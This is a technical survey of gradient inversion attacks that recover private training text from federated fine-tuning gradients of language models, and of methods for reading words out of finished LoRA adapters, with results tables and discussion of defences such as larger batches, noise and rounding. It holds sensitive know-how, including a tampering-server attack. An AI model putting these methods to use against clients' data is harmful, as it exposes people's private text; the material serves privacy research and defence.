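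Neither method works well on more than a few sentences. The usual score is ROUGE-1, which measures the overlap in single tokens between the recovered and original texts, regardless of order. (ROUGE-2 does the same for pairs of neighbouring tokens, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of tokens that both texts share in the same order, allowing gaps.) On GPT-2, with one short sentence from the CoLA dataset, TAG scored 7.0% and LAMP 73.3%. With eight sentences in the batch, LAMP's score fell to 8.9%.

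### Testing every token in the vocabulary

Those scores come from *DAGER*, in which Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues (2024) replaced the optimisation with an exact search. They apply the span test to the gradient of the query matrix in the first attention layer. They prove that the gradient's input side equals the full span of the layer's inputs if the batch has fewer token positions than the layer has dimensions and the error signals are linearly independent. Every true input then lies in the span, while a random vector has probability zero of doing so.

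What makes a search possible is that the input to the first layer depends only on the token and, in models like GPT-2, its position. An attacker can therefore compute the input vector z for every vocabulary item at every position and measure its distance from the span:

$$d(z) = \|z - Pz\|$$

Here P projects onto the span. In exact arithmetic, a true input would have distance zero, but rounding can make it slightly larger, so the attacker accepts any candidate whose distance is below a small threshold.

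Petrov and colleagues give an example on GPT-2 with a batch of 32 sentences (391 tokens). The first-layer test cut the possible opening tokens from about 50,000 to fewer than 300, though at most 32 could be correct. Some of the extra candidates were probably words from elsewhere in the batch, since adding and subtracting true inputs can produce the input for a word at a position where it never appeared.

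### How word order comes back

The attacker can use the second attention layer's gradient to eliminate false candidates and determine the order of the tokens. In a decoder such as GPT-2 or Llama, the first layer's attention mixes information from earlier tokens, but not later ones, into each vector that reaches the second layer. So the attacker can run a short prefix through the first layer and check whether the result lies in the span of the second layer's gradient.

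Suppose the first test returned "dog", "bites" and "man", and the second confirmed "dog" as an opening. The attacker then tries "dog bites" and "dog man". If the client's sentence was "dog bites man", only the vector for "dog bites" passes, so the attacker extends that phrase next. Wrong continuations fail immediately, so the attacker doesn't have to try every possible sentence. In the example with 391 tokens, adding the second test left exactly the 32 true opening tokens.

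Llama and many other recent models apply rotary position embeddings inside the attention calculation, not to the layer's input. The first test therefore returns an unordered set of tokens, and the order has to come entirely from the second test.

Encoders such as BERT are harder because every position attends to every other, so no prefix can be checked alone. Petrov and colleagues had to limit the search to 10 million sequences. With eight sentences from Rotten Tomatoes, a set of film reviews, they scored 37.1% on BERT, against 100.0% on GPT-2. Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) calculate in *TIGER* that two sequences of 16 tokens allow about 10³⁵ arrangements for an encoder with rotary positions. Their attack, which optimises all the positions together, often finds the right words in the wrong order. On a single 256-token sequence, it reached a ROUGE-1 of 64.5% but a ROUGE-L of 26.5%.

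### Fewer tokens than dimensions

The span test can separate true tokens from wrong ones only if the span doesn't fill the whole space. A random vector of length 1 in d dimensions typically lies √(1 − b/d) from a span of b dimensions. GPT-2 has 768 dimensions, so with 391 independent inputs, a wrong token should be about 0.70 from the span and a true one almost zero. The wrong token's distance falls to 0.10 with 760 inputs and to zero with 768.

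The measured scores follow this closely. The table gives ROUGE-1 for Petrov and colleagues' attack on Rotten Tomatoes:

| Sentences in batch | GPT-2 (768 dimensions) | GPT-2 Large (1,280) | Llama-2 7B (4,096) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 32 | 98.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 64 | 2.8% | 44.1% | 97.9% |
| 128 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% |

Larger models leak more from one gradient because their vectors are longer. Sentence length matters only because it affects the total number of tokens. The attack on GPT-2 perfectly recovered 512-token extracts from court cases, one at a time, while LAMP scored 10.1%. The attack is also faster than its predecessors at small batch sizes. It took 3.5 hours to process 100 batches of eight sentences, compared with about 10 hours for TAG and 50 for LAMP. A batch of 128 on Llama-2 took more than two hours.

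Most of these tests used a classification loss, where the only target is a label such as "positive", so the recovered words must have come from the input. When Petrov and colleagues switched to next-token prediction, the scores stayed above 99%. The small shortfall came from the last token of each sequence, which is never an input.

For models with rotary positions, the limit at the first layer is a little looser than in the theorem. A repeated token gives the same input vector each time, so the input vectors span one dimension per distinct token rather than one per position. At the second layer, a repeated token's vectors differ with context, so each occurrence counts separately.

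### A LoRA gradient shows at most r directions

With LoRA, the server receives gradients only for A and B. B's input is Ax, which has only r numbers, so the span test fails for B once there are r independent inputs. A's gradient has r rows, each a full-length weighted sum of all the inputs in the batch. These rows can span all the inputs only if the batch has at most r tokens. In a larger batch, they span only part of the space spanned by the inputs, and a true input will normally lie outside that part.

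In the earlier example, "tax" is at (1, 0, 0) and "river" is at (0, 1, 0). Suppose a rank-1 adapter has B = (1, 0)ᵀ, which is nonzero because A gets no gradient while B is zero. The gradient for A is then a single row proportional to (2, 1, 0). Neither word's embedding is a multiple of that row, so the test rejects both words even though both occurred. When there are too many tokens, the test can therefore miss words on A's side, whereas on B's side it gives false positives.

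The condition therefore changes from "fewer tokens than dimensions" to "no more tokens than the rank". Petrov and colleagues recovered about 95% of the text from LoRA gradients of Llama-3.1 8B, but they used rank 256 and a batch of four short sentences, and they first trained the adapter for three epochs so that B would no longer be zero. Most adapters have much lower ranks. In *MineGrad*, Sami, Sen and Güler (2026) put the typical range at 1 to 64 and found that the same attack performed much worse on 16-token sequences once the rank dropped below 16.

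*When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) notes that a gradient reconstructed from the two LoRA factors often has most of its strength in a few directions, so fewer than the nominal r are usable. *FedSpy-LLM* (2026) treats this shortage of directions as a problem of ambiguity, because many plausible sequences would produce nearly the same gradient. It penalizes the part of each guessed embedding that lies outside the visible directions. This can help to choose between guesses, but it can't restore information that the gradient lacks.

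A server that tampers with the model can exceed the rank limit. Sami and colleagues demonstrated this in a simulation of 100 users fine-tuning text classifiers with LoRA. At rank 4, with sequences of 16 tokens, ROUGE-L was 1.0 on a 0-to-1 scale for three of the four models on all five datasets, and 0.91 to 0.94 for BERT-large. The attack recovered 97.8–99.8% of tokens with eight sequences in the batch and 41.6–52.2% with 64. The tampering isn't designed to preserve the model's accuracy, so a user who watched the training loss might notice it. It also has to happen before training, so someone who only downloads a finished adapter can't use this attack.

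### Averaging over more text

Clients can make inversion harder by computing each gradient over a larger batch. Li and Li (2026), in *SOMP*, measured the effect on GPT-J-6B with IMDB film reviews of up to 512 tokens. The table shows ROUGE-1:

| Reviews in batch | LAMP | DAGER | SOMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.9% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| 2 | 12.7% | 93.2% | 98.3% |
| 4 | 5.1% | 88.5% | 94.4% |
| 8 | 1.3% | 69.3% | 88.4% |

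Eight reviews at the full 512 tokens would make 4,096 positions, which equals the number of dimensions in GPT-J-6B. SOMP performs better because it doesn't rely on the span test alone. It scores tokens separately for each attention head, uses the language model to assemble the best ones into candidate sentences, and then searches for a small set of candidates whose gradients add up to the observed one. Removing that last step worsened the results most.

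With batches of 16 reviews, DAGER scored 31.6% and SOMP 76.4%. Li and Li label these scores ROUGE-L, but the figures beside them for smaller batches reappear in their appendix as ROUGE-2, so it isn't clear which measure they used. They report that SOMP still recovers meaningful text from batches of 128 reviews. Larger batches hinder the attacks, but relying on them for privacy would be unwise.

### Several local steps

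In many federated systems, a client trains for several steps and sends only the total change in its weights. Petrov and colleagues found that most of the text can still be recovered from this total. They trained GPT-2 on 16 Rotten Tomatoes sentences in mini-batches of four, and the recovered text had a ROUGE-1 score of 95.4% after 10 passes over the data (40 steps) and 96.0% after 20 passes.

The reason is that the first layer's inputs don't change during training as long as the embeddings stay fixed. The error signals differ from step to step, but with plain gradient descent the total is still

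$$\Delta W = -\eta \sum_i \Big(\sum_t \delta_{i,t}\Big) x_i^\top$$

where t counts the steps. The inputs x_i, and so the span, are the same as for one step. At the second layer this is only approximately true, because its inputs shift as the first layer's weights change. Raising the learning rate from 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁴ brought the score down to 84.2%, which fits this explanation. What matters most is how many different inputs went into the update, and repeating the same 16 sentences adds none.

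### Noise and rounding

Adding random noise to the gradient does more damage to the exact search. Noise gives every direction some strength, so the boundary of the span blurs and true tokens no longer fall within a tight threshold. Kalikman and colleagues built TIGER to tolerate this. It treats the unknown embedding as a continuous vector, moves it to reduce its distance from the spans of the first 15 layers together, and only then looks up the nearest token by cosine similarity. They compared it with DAGER on Gemma 3 4B, using 16-token sequences and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every entry of the gradient. The scores are again ROUGE-1:

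| Noise σ | DAGER, 1 sequence | TIGER, 1 sequence | TIGER, 8 sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 98.8% | 92.2% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.0% | 97.4% | 83.9% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.0% | 94.1% | 27.8% |
| 10⁻³ | 0.0% | 71.1% | 19.4% |

DAGER's zeros may be due as much to its fixed threshold as to a lack of information in the gradient, since TIGER finds plenty of information in the same data. But TIGER has an advantage because it assumes the attacker knows the batch size and sequence lengths, which DAGER doesn't require.

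Scores around 20% are hard to interpret. In the noise-free tests on an encoder, LAMP's score rose from 9.8% with one sequence to 23.3% with 16, even though larger batches are harder to recover. Some of that overlap is probably common words matching by chance, which is more likely because the scoring rule pairs each recovered sequence with the original it matches best.

Kalikman and colleagues found that fine-tuning accuracy hardly fell until the noise level σ exceeded 10⁻², but they ran the attacks only up to 10⁻³. Noise ten times stronger than any they tested the attacks against might therefore be a practical defence, protecting the text with little loss of accuracy. They also did not include the gradient clipping that formal differential privacy requires.

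Rounding has a similar effect. When Kalikman and colleagues stored the gradients in BF16, a 16-bit number format, TIGER's score with four sequences fell from 99.1% to 94.5%, while DAGER's fell to zero. Petrov and colleagues had reported DAGER scores above 99% at 16-bit precision on Llama-3.1 8B. The two experiments used different models and thresholds, and perhaps different 16-bit formats, so DAGER's exact search seems to depend on such details more than its original scores suggest.

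### Why a published adapter is different

Almost all the text was still recoverable after 80 local training steps, but that test used 16 short sentences, full weight matrices and plain gradient descent, and the attacker had the starting weights. A published LoRA adapter usually differs in all four respects, so the result doesn't show that text can be recovered as easily from a finished adapter.

The rank alone rules out the exact search for almost any document. In a rank-8 adapter on a Llama-type model, each matrix yields eight weighted sums of its training inputs once someone has subtracted the random starting value A₀. The first layer's query, key and value matrices receive the same inputs, so together they provide at most 24 independent sums. If the training text contains more than 24 distinct tokens, the true tokens will normally lie outside the span of these sums and fail the test.

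Without A₀, its random values obscure even the sums of inputs. Adam's rescaling also means that the rows are no longer exact sums. Word order is even harder to recover, because the second-layer check requires the layer's inputs from training, which changed as the adapter changed. After long training, a model may reproduce its training text when prompted, but gradient inversion does not use this.

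A token that occurred often, or with large errors, may still pull some directions of the adapter towards its embedding. One can then only look for embeddings that are unusually similar to those directions. Unlike the span test on a small gradient, this doesn't separate the tokens that occurred from those that resemble them.

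## Projecting a finished update onto the vocabulary

A finished adapter rarely has enough directions for the span test, but one can still see which tokens its strongest directions resemble. The procedure breaks each weight update into directions, subtracts what the adapter has in common with other adapters, scores every token against what remains, and adds up the scores across the model to produce a ranked list of words.

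Interpretability researchers first used this method on pretrained weights. When a matrix writes to the residual stream, its output directions lie in the same space as the output embeddings, so researchers could find the tokens that best matched each direction without running the model. In GPT-2 models, the weights of single neurons often matched unrelated tokens. The leading directions of a matrix's singular value decomposition more often matched related ones, especially in later layers.

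*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) decomposes the output embedding matrix itself with five lines of code. In GPT-OSS-120B, the strongest direction gives punctuation and function words such as "the" and "for", while a weaker one gives software terms such as "Arguments" and "Dependencies". In Gemma-2-2B, the strongest direction gives English words in pre-nineteenth-century spellings.

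Those lists reflect everything the model saw in pretraining. A weight update excludes the original weights, so its directions should reflect the fine-tuning text. But projecting them onto the vocabulary still uses the model's output embedding table, which favours some words regardless of the update. In Gemma-2-2B, the table's first singular value is 3.8 times its second, so a direction that aligns even slightly with the first singular vector will have old spellings among its top tokens.

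### Breaking the update into directions

An adapter file stores the factors B and A. The columns of B are partly arbitrary, even though they are the obvious vectors to look up. If one file has the columns b₁ and b₂, another file with exactly the same effect can have b₁ + b₂ and b₂, and looking up the first column would return different words for the two files.

The singular value decomposition removes this ambiguity, and Han and colleagues compute it without multiplying out the large matrix. They first apply a QR decomposition, which writes each factor as a matrix of perpendicular unit columns times a small r × r matrix:

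$$B = Q_B R_B, \qquad A^\top = Q_A R_A, \qquad \Delta W = Q_B\,(R_B R_A^\top)\,Q_A^\top$$

The matrix in brackets is only r × r. If its singular value decomposition is ÛΣV̂ᵀ, then U = Q_BÛ and V = Q_AV̂ contain the directions of the full update:

$$\Delta W = \sum_{k=1}^{r} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

Here u_k is an output direction, v_k is the matching input direction, and σ_k is their strength. By Han and colleagues' cost formulas, decomposing a rank-8 update to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix this way takes on the order of half a million operations, compared with 134 million for decomposing the full product.

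The number of the r directions worth looking up depends on the adapter. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) compared the vectors that LoRA adapters add to a model as it processes text, using 20 tokens from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly every pair of these vectors had a cosine close to 1 or −1. Each adapter had in effect learned to add a single vector with varying strength and sign, so one output direction probably contains most of what a lookup could recover.

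Adapters that store a whole document, by contrast, spread the update across many directions. Swadha and colleagues estimated that about 12 of 16 directions contribute substantially to their recitation adapters at rank 16, and 41 of 64 at rank 64. Looking up only the first direction of each matrix would miss most of the update.

### Choosing the embedding table

Only directions that lie in the residual stream can match a token embedding. Which table to use depends on the side of the matrix and the layer:

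| Direction | Compare with | What a match suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Input side of the first layer's query, key and value | Input embeddings | A token the model read |
| Input side of later layers | Output embeddings, with caution | A token the model was about to predict |
| Output side of attention output and down | Output embeddings | A token that training made more or less likely |

For the output side, Swadha and colleagues use all 72 matrices in Qwen3-8B that write to the residual stream. They pass each direction through the model's final normalisation and then its output embedding:

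$$z_k = W_U(\gamma \odot u_k)$$

W_U is the output embedding matrix, and γ contains the learned weights that the final normalisation multiplies each coordinate by. The result z_k has one score for each token in the vocabulary. The normalisation also divides the residual stream by its length, but this scales every score at a position by the same factor, so it does not change their ranking.

The score is a dot product, and the highest-scoring tokens are those whose logits would rise most if the model added this direction just before its output. Adding the same direction in an early layer can have other effects, because the later layers process it further. A lookup doesn't account for those effects, so it is more reliable for late layers.

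On the input side of the first layer, the aim is to find a stored copy of an embedding, and cosine similarity suits that better than the dot product. The candidate embeddings should first go through that layer's normalisation, since the matrix received them in that form. The choice of score can change the result. Suppose one token's embedding has length 2 and a cosine of 0.3 with the direction, and another's has length 1 and a cosine of 0.5. The first token ranks first by dot product, with 0.6 against 0.5, but the second ranks first by cosine.

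For most adapters, the output side is the better place to start, because it contains no random starting values.

### Subtracting what adapters share

Two adapters for the same base model may share a lot that is unrelated to their documents. Swadha and colleagues compared 20 adapters that a hypernetwork had generated from different skills and found an average cosine similarity of 0.878 between their updates. Projecting these updates onto the vocabulary would mostly return the same words for each adapter.

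They therefore centred the updates, which means subtracting the average of all 20 from each one. This left 11.6% of the energy (the squared length). That figure follows from the cosine. If n updates have equal length and an average cosine of c, the share left after centring is

$$(1 - c)\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right) = 0.122 \times 0.95 = 0.116$$

The centred updates had an average cosine of −0.051 with each other. Unrelated vectors centred the same way would average about −1/19, or −0.053, so little of the common part remained.

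The cosines are cheap to compute because the inner product of two updates needs only r × r matrices:

$$\langle B_iA_i,\, B_jA_j\rangle = \mathrm{tr}\big((B_i^\top B_j)(A_jA_i^\top)\big)$$

A drawback of centring is that it can raise the update's rank. A rank-8 update minus the average of 20 such updates can have rank 160, and the extra directions come from the other adapters. With 20 adapters, each of the others is subtracted at only a twentieth of its strength. With three, the centred update is two thirds of the original minus a third of each of the other two, so words from the others can appear in its list as words that training suppressed. Someone who has downloaded a single adapter can't centre it without finding or training others for the same base model.

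### Centring adapters trained by gradient descent

A single hypernetwork generates all of its adapters, so their resemblance isn't surprising. Adapters from separate training runs are much less alike. *Mostly Reading* compared 150 rank-8 adapters, each trained on its own Wikipedia article, and found an average cosine of only 0.0066. By the formula above, centring would remove about 1.3% of their energy, and half of that comes from each adapter's own contribution to the average.

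These adapters do have something in common. On the output side, *Mostly Reading* measured an overlap of 0.155, on a scale where 1 means the same set of directions and random directions would give 0.051. The cosine between two adapters can miss such similarity because their input sides are random. The paper calculates that even two adapters receiving identical gradients would have a cosine of only about 0.0018 if their A matrices stayed near independent random starts.

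Subtracting the average doesn't remove output directions that adapters share in this way. Suppose every adapter contains the same output direction u, paired with its own random input direction v_i. The average is u times the average of the v_i, and the centred update is

$$u v_i^\top - u\bar v^\top = u(v_i - \bar v)^\top$$

Its output direction is still exactly u, so a lookup returns the same shared words as before. For adapters from separate training runs, one would have to find the output directions that recur across many adapters and project those out. Swadha and colleagues used a different procedure on their hypernetwork's adapters.

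Centring also made no measurable difference when *Mostly Reading* used distances between updates to choose an adapter for a new document. That test compared whole updates, though, and did not examine the words recovered from them.

### The sign problem

A singular vector has no fixed sign, because flipping the signs of both u_k and v_k leaves their product unchanged. Each direction therefore gives two lists of tokens, one from the top of the ranking and one from the bottom, and the decomposition doesn't determine which list comes from which end.

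In a pretrained model, the word lists at both ends of a direction can be informative. For example, one direction in a GPT-2 attention head has words about fire at one end and words about ice at the other. In a weight update, one end should hold words from the training text and the other should hold words the base model would have used instead, so mixing them up would put the wrong words in the reconstruction.

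One can usually determine the sign by running typical text through the base model and checking the inputs to the matrix. If their dot products with v_k are mostly positive, the adapter mostly adds u_k, and the words it promotes are at the top of the list. If the dot products are mostly negative, the promoted words are at the bottom.

Another option is to square the scores, which removes their sign. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (Qiu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) does this on the input side, where the goal is only to find which words the adapter responds to. On the output side, squaring would put promoted and suppressed words in the same list.

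### Directions with nearly equal strength

The individual directions are well defined only if their strengths differ. Suppose an update has two output directions of strength 1, one pointing exactly at "tax" and the other at "river". Their sum and difference, rescaled to length 1, are then an equally valid pair of directions. A lookup on the sum would return both words, each with a cosine of 0.71. A lookup on the difference would put "tax" and "river" at opposite ends of the ranking, as if training had promoted one and suppressed the other.

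Exact ties are unlikely in practice, but near-ties are almost as bad. A disturbance of 0.01 linking two directions rotates both by 32° if their strengths are 1.01 and 1, but by only about half a degree if their strengths are 2 and 1.

This matters most for adapters that store long documents. If 12 of an adapter's 16 directions contribute substantially, many of their strengths must be fairly close together, so the individual directions may be arbitrary mixtures. The space that a group of them spans is much more stable. One can therefore score a token e by how strongly it responds to all the directions together:

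$$\sum_k \sigma_k^2\,(u_k \cdot e)^2 = \|\Delta W^\top e\|^2$$

The right-hand side contains no singular vectors, so it doesn't depend on their signs or on rotations among directions with equal singular values. However, the score doesn't distinguish promoted words from suppressed ones or show which words share a direction. A reader might use it to choose the words, then look at individual directions to see how they group.

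### Combining the layers

Each matrix gives its own ranking, so the last step merges the rankings. Swadha and colleagues weight the words by singular value across all 72 matrices and keep the top 100 as the adapter's keywords. This weighting makes sense because a direction with a tiny singular value hardly changes the model's output. Han and colleagues weight by singular value for a similar reason when they combine the directions of one matrix in a learned encoder.

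Raw strengths favour the matrices that changed most. Zhang and colleagues found the largest initial LoRA gradients in early layers, where the output table fits least well. If the finished update follows the same pattern, its strongest directions will be among the hardest to read. For its comparisons, *Mostly Reading* scales every matrix's update to the same total size so that no layer dominates. The same scaling would work for a vocabulary lookup.

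Some evidence supports giving late layers more weight. In all four models that *Mostly Reading* tested, the distances between adapters best matched the distances between their documents in the final third of the network. On Llama-3.1-8B, the rank correlation rose from 0.242 with all layers to 0.296 with the eight best layers, which were chosen on half the adapters and tested on the other half. These correlations show where the topic affects the weights, but the effect may not consist of directions that align with token embeddings.

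### What the keyword reader finds

Swadha and colleagues checked their keywords against the original documents. About 29 of an adapter's top 40 words (73%) appeared in the document the adapter came from. Only 11% appeared in other documents from the test set. Without centring, the figures were 40% and 8%.

The comparison with other documents matters because any list of common words would score well on its own document. The gap of 62 percentage points shows that the list depends on the particular skill. Centring nearly doubled the gap from 32 points, so most of the keywords' usefulness for these adapters depends on having other adapters to subtract.

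The percentages measure how many of the listed words are correct, not how much of the document they cover. A skill document usually has a few hundred to a few thousand words, so 29 correct ones leave out most of it, but they are enough to recognise it. In a test on 537 adapters not used to develop the method, Swadha and colleagues scored each adapter's keywords against its own document and against the most similar other document. A randomly chosen true match outscored a randomly chosen false one 90.5% of the time. Someone with a document and an adapter said to contain it could use this score as a quick check without any training, but it wouldn't detect a single changed instruction.

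The keywords are much less useful for rebuilding the document. Swadha and colleagues trained a small model to write a skill from the keywords alone, and its documents covered 16.1% of the original's key instructions. Coverage fell to 3.3% with keywords from the wrong adapter, so the right keywords do help, but looking up the most similar training document covered more, at 26.9%.

Keywords from the right adapter also made the document easier to predict than keywords from a wrong one, saving about 120 bits per 1,000 tokens. That is more than enough to identify the skill but far too little to recover the exact text. The wrong keywords may have misled the writer, which would inflate the saving. Methods that run the adapter recovered far more.

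These adapters also came from a hypernetwork, so the argument about gradients doesn't explain why they contain the words. A likely reason is that Swadha and colleagues used the version trained to store documents. Its adapters have to make the model more likely to produce a document's words, which means pushing the residual stream towards those words' output embeddings. Adapters made in other ways may not be as easy to read.

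### Results on adapters trained by gradient descent

Swadha and colleagues also tried the lookup on adapters from ordinary training, with much weaker results. Three of these adapters were for Qwen2.5-7B and were trained to play ALFWorld, a household game in which the model types commands. The first was trained only on expert games. The researchers added a different hidden rule to the training games for each of the other two. One rule was to type "inventory" just before the winning move, and the other was to type "look" just after first picking something up.

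The researchers looked up the strongest output directions of the attention output and down matrices, with and without centring. The rule words ranked first, but they also ranked first for the adapter without a hidden rule. Most of the game's commands ranked first in some layer, for some direction and sign, so the lookup found the game's vocabulary but couldn't identify the rule.

Part of the problem was scoring each word by its best rank anywhere in the model. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, so reading both ends of all 16 directions in two matrices per layer would give 1,792 lists, and a command has many chances to rank first in one of them. A score pooled across the lists would be less likely to be high by chance. But a better score might not have been enough, because all three adapters learned from the same games and the other two differed by a single extra command. By the argument above, centring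 may also have failed to remove output directions that the three shared.

A smaller experiment on Qwen3-4B used behavioural adapters, which come from context distillation. The recovered words matched 6.6% of the original document's content, compared with none for a wrong adapter, but they didn't help the base model predict the answers that the document would have produced. The 6.6% is uncertain because it comes from the study's table and conflicts with the accompanying text. According to the accompanying text, no method of this kind beat the wrong-adapter control by more than four points.

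One would expect weak results for behavioural adapters, because their output sides point towards words in the answers. An adapter for "always reply in French" would push towards French words, and its token list might not include "always", "reply" or "French".

### Has a lookup reconstructed text?

No published study appears to have taken a finished language-model adapter, looked up the tokens nearest to its directions, and reconstructed running text from those tokens alone. Someone may have tried this informally, for example in a blog or forum post. The closest published methods either recover only individual words or start from something other than a finished adapter.

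*Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (2026) recovers text from the gradients that clients send during training rather than from a finished update. In 1,280 trials with batches of up to 256 sentences, the number of tokens recoverable from the gradients stayed slightly below the number of neurons in the adapter's narrow middle layer. A LoRA adapter's rank imposes the same kind of limit.

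The closest success with finished adapters is in image generation. Qiu and colleagues wanted to find out what an adapter draws when its uploader hasn't disclosed it. Their method searches the vocabulary for words that match the adapter's input side. In an image generator, some matrices receive the encoded text of the prompt directly, so the researchers can compute the exact input for any candidate word without generating an image. They score it as

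$$g = (v_1 \cdot \hat h)^2\,(v_2 \cdot \hat h)^2$$

where ĥ is the candidate's encoded vector, scaled to length 1, and v₁ and v₂ are the two strongest input directions. Multiplying the two terms means that a word has to match both directions to score well.

The search tries single vocabulary entries and then joins up to three of them, because the tokenizer often splits a name into pieces. It keeps about 50 candidates for each group of layers, combines them into prompts, and improves the prompts over 100 rounds of selection. The method generates images only after these rounds, both with and without the adapter, and chooses the prompt whose images are consistent and clearly due to the adapter.

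For an adapter of the game character Chun-Li, several of the joined words contained the full string "chunli". For an adapter of Brad Pitt, "brad" and "pitt" appeared in separate joined words. The search also found both names of Elise Rowan, an invented person. The generated images matched the hidden subject closely, with an average cosine distance of 0.114 from reference images, compared with 0.383 for the best competing method that also had no example images.

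These results show that a lookup on a finished adapter can recover specific words from its training. But the final choice depended on the images, so the scores don't measure the lookup alone. The task is also much easier than recovering a document. An image adapter usually learns one subject, often with the same trigger word in every caption, and that word can dominate the strongest directions, while in a document hundreds of different words compete for those directions.

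### Why the result has no order

A lookup gives each token a single score for the whole adapter, which doesn't show where in the text the token occurred. A word that occurred ten times may get a higher score, but it still appears only once in the list. A long name may appear as separate pieces, and the scores don't show that the pieces belong together.

The update contains some information about word order. Each training position contributes an input paired with an error signal, and the input depends on the words before it. One could recover the sequence "dog bites" if training on "dog bites man" left a readable input for "dog" paired with a readable output for "bites", but in an adapter on the usual seven matrices, no matrix has token embeddings on both sides.

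Connecting a readable input with a readable output requires tracing which inputs to the gate and up matrices activate which hidden units, and then what the down matrix writes when those units are active. Both steps depend on the base model's weights and on the other words in the text, so tracing them amounts to running part of the model. Swadha and colleagues instead used a second search to match the adapter with complete instruction lines from other documents. Those lines already have a word order, but it may differ from that of the document the adapter was made from.

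## What distorts the projection, and how to test a result

A projected word list can miss words from the training text and can include words that never occurred there. Training causes some of these errors by mixing, rescaling or obscuring the traces of individual tokens. The embedding table causes others because some tokens rank high for many different directions.

### Many steps, few directions

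A rank-8 adapter has only eight directions in each matrix to hold the sum of hundreds or thousands of training steps, so each direction is a mixture. If a direction is an equal mixture of n perpendicular embeddings, its cosine with each of them is 1/√n. With 25 words the cosine is 0.2, clearly above the best match for a random direction. With 200 words it falls to 0.07, which is no better than that match, so the true words can't be distinguished from false ones.

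Tokens contribute unequally to a real weight update. A token's error signal shrinks as the model learns to predict it, so words learned in the first few steps soon stop contributing, while words that stay hard to predict contribute throughout training. The list of projected tokens should therefore favour words that occurred often and remained surprising, and a name that occurred once will usually be missing.

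### Adam's rescaling

Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its square, and divides the former by the square root of the latter. On the first step the size of the gradient cancels out, and every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by the learning rate. In the earlier example with "tax" and "river", a first Adam step on the full matrix would give

$$\Delta W = -\eta\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1 & 0\\ -1 & 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

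The two words now leave equally strong traces, although "tax" had the larger error. The two singular values are also equal, so the decomposition may return the sum and difference of the words instead of the words themselves.

Real embeddings have few zeros, and keeping only the signs of their entries harms the span test more than the lookup. If a vector's entries are roughly Gaussian, the vector of their signs has a cosine of √(2/π), or about 0.80, with the original. A lookup can still find the true word, since its cosine falls by only a fifth. The span test fails because the sign vector, scaled to length 1, has a component of length about 0.6 outside the span of the inputs.

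Later steps depend on each weight's gradient history, so the total update has no simple formula. In a LoRA adapter, Adam rescales the gradients of A and B separately. The weight update still has rank at most r, but even the columns of B, which start at zero, are no longer exact sums of error signals.

### The random start of A

The input side becomes readable only once the part that training adds to A is larger than A's random initial values. If a token has a cosine of 0.5 with the trained part of a row, and that part is a tenth as long as the random part, the token's cosine with the whole row is only 0.05. If the two parts are equally long, it is 0.35.

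With 4,096 inputs and the usual uniform initialization, the entries of A start between −1/64 and 1/64, with a typical size of 0.009. At a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, Adam can move an entry by about 0.005 in 25 steps, and by less if the gradient changes sign. Swadha and colleagues found that a rank-16 recitation adapter stored a 1,451-token document exactly after 25 steps. If they used a similar learning rate, the adapter had stored the document while A still consisted mostly of its random initial values.

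### Deeper layers

Beyond the first layer, a matrix's inputs are no longer plain token embeddings. Projecting one onto the token embeddings can return likely continuations instead of the word at that position, as in the Messi example.

Output directions have a related problem. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) points out that projection onto the vocabulary is not a causal intervention and misses effects in subspaces that the output table doesn't cover. A direction added in layer 5 may cause layer 20 to write "Paris" even if the direction doesn't resemble the embedding of "Paris".

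A large part of what a model learns may work this way. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copied the weights of single hidden units from instruction-tuned Llama models into their base models and measured how far each copy restored an internal signal associated with following an instruction. For the instruction to answer in capital letters, the most effective units were mostly in shallow layers, and their projections onto the vocabulary were more abstract than those of later units. Averaged over six kinds of instruction, the gate and up weights identified the important units much better than the down weights did. An output-side lookup can read the down weights but not the gate and up weights, so it misses the weights that were better at identifying these units.

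The useful layers may differ from one adapter to another. In Swadha and colleagues' adapter with the hidden "inventory" rule, the first nine layers alone produced no rule-following, while the middle and upper layers did. The MLP updates mattered most in this adapter too. With only those updates in place, the model won while following the rule in 92% of development games, compared with 7% with only the attention updates.

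### Frequent tokens, hubs and rare tokens

Some tokens appear in the list because of the embedding table. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found that many models have a few outlier dimensions in their last layer, which take extreme values for most inputs. Together with the output embeddings, these dimensions favour frequent tokens. An update direction with even a small component along one of them may therefore put "the" and "and" in the list for any document.

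Fine-tuning can strengthen this tendency. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, trained all the attention and MLP weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B on several kinds of text, without LoRA. Altaf then projected the strongest output direction of each layer's down matrix onto the vocabulary and correlated the scores with token frequency in the training data. The average correlation in the last third of the network was 0.25 after instruction tuning, 0.19 after training on code and 0.09 after training on Wikipedia. Only about one random direction in twenty exceeded 0.19. Frequent tokens crowd the lists in late layers, which are otherwise the best place for a lookup.

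A hub is a token that is among the nearest neighbours of unusually many vectors. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, gave five models 50,000 short passages from each of three collections and recorded the ten likeliest next tokens after each passage. They counted a token as a hub if it appeared in at least 100 of these lists. Every model had at least one token that appeared in more than 10,000 lists, and the leading hubs were the newline, "the", "and" and the comma. On one collection, Pythia's top guess was right 39% of the time when it was a hub and 28% when it wasn't. Hubs are therefore useful for prediction, but they don't help someone looking for a document's distinctive words.

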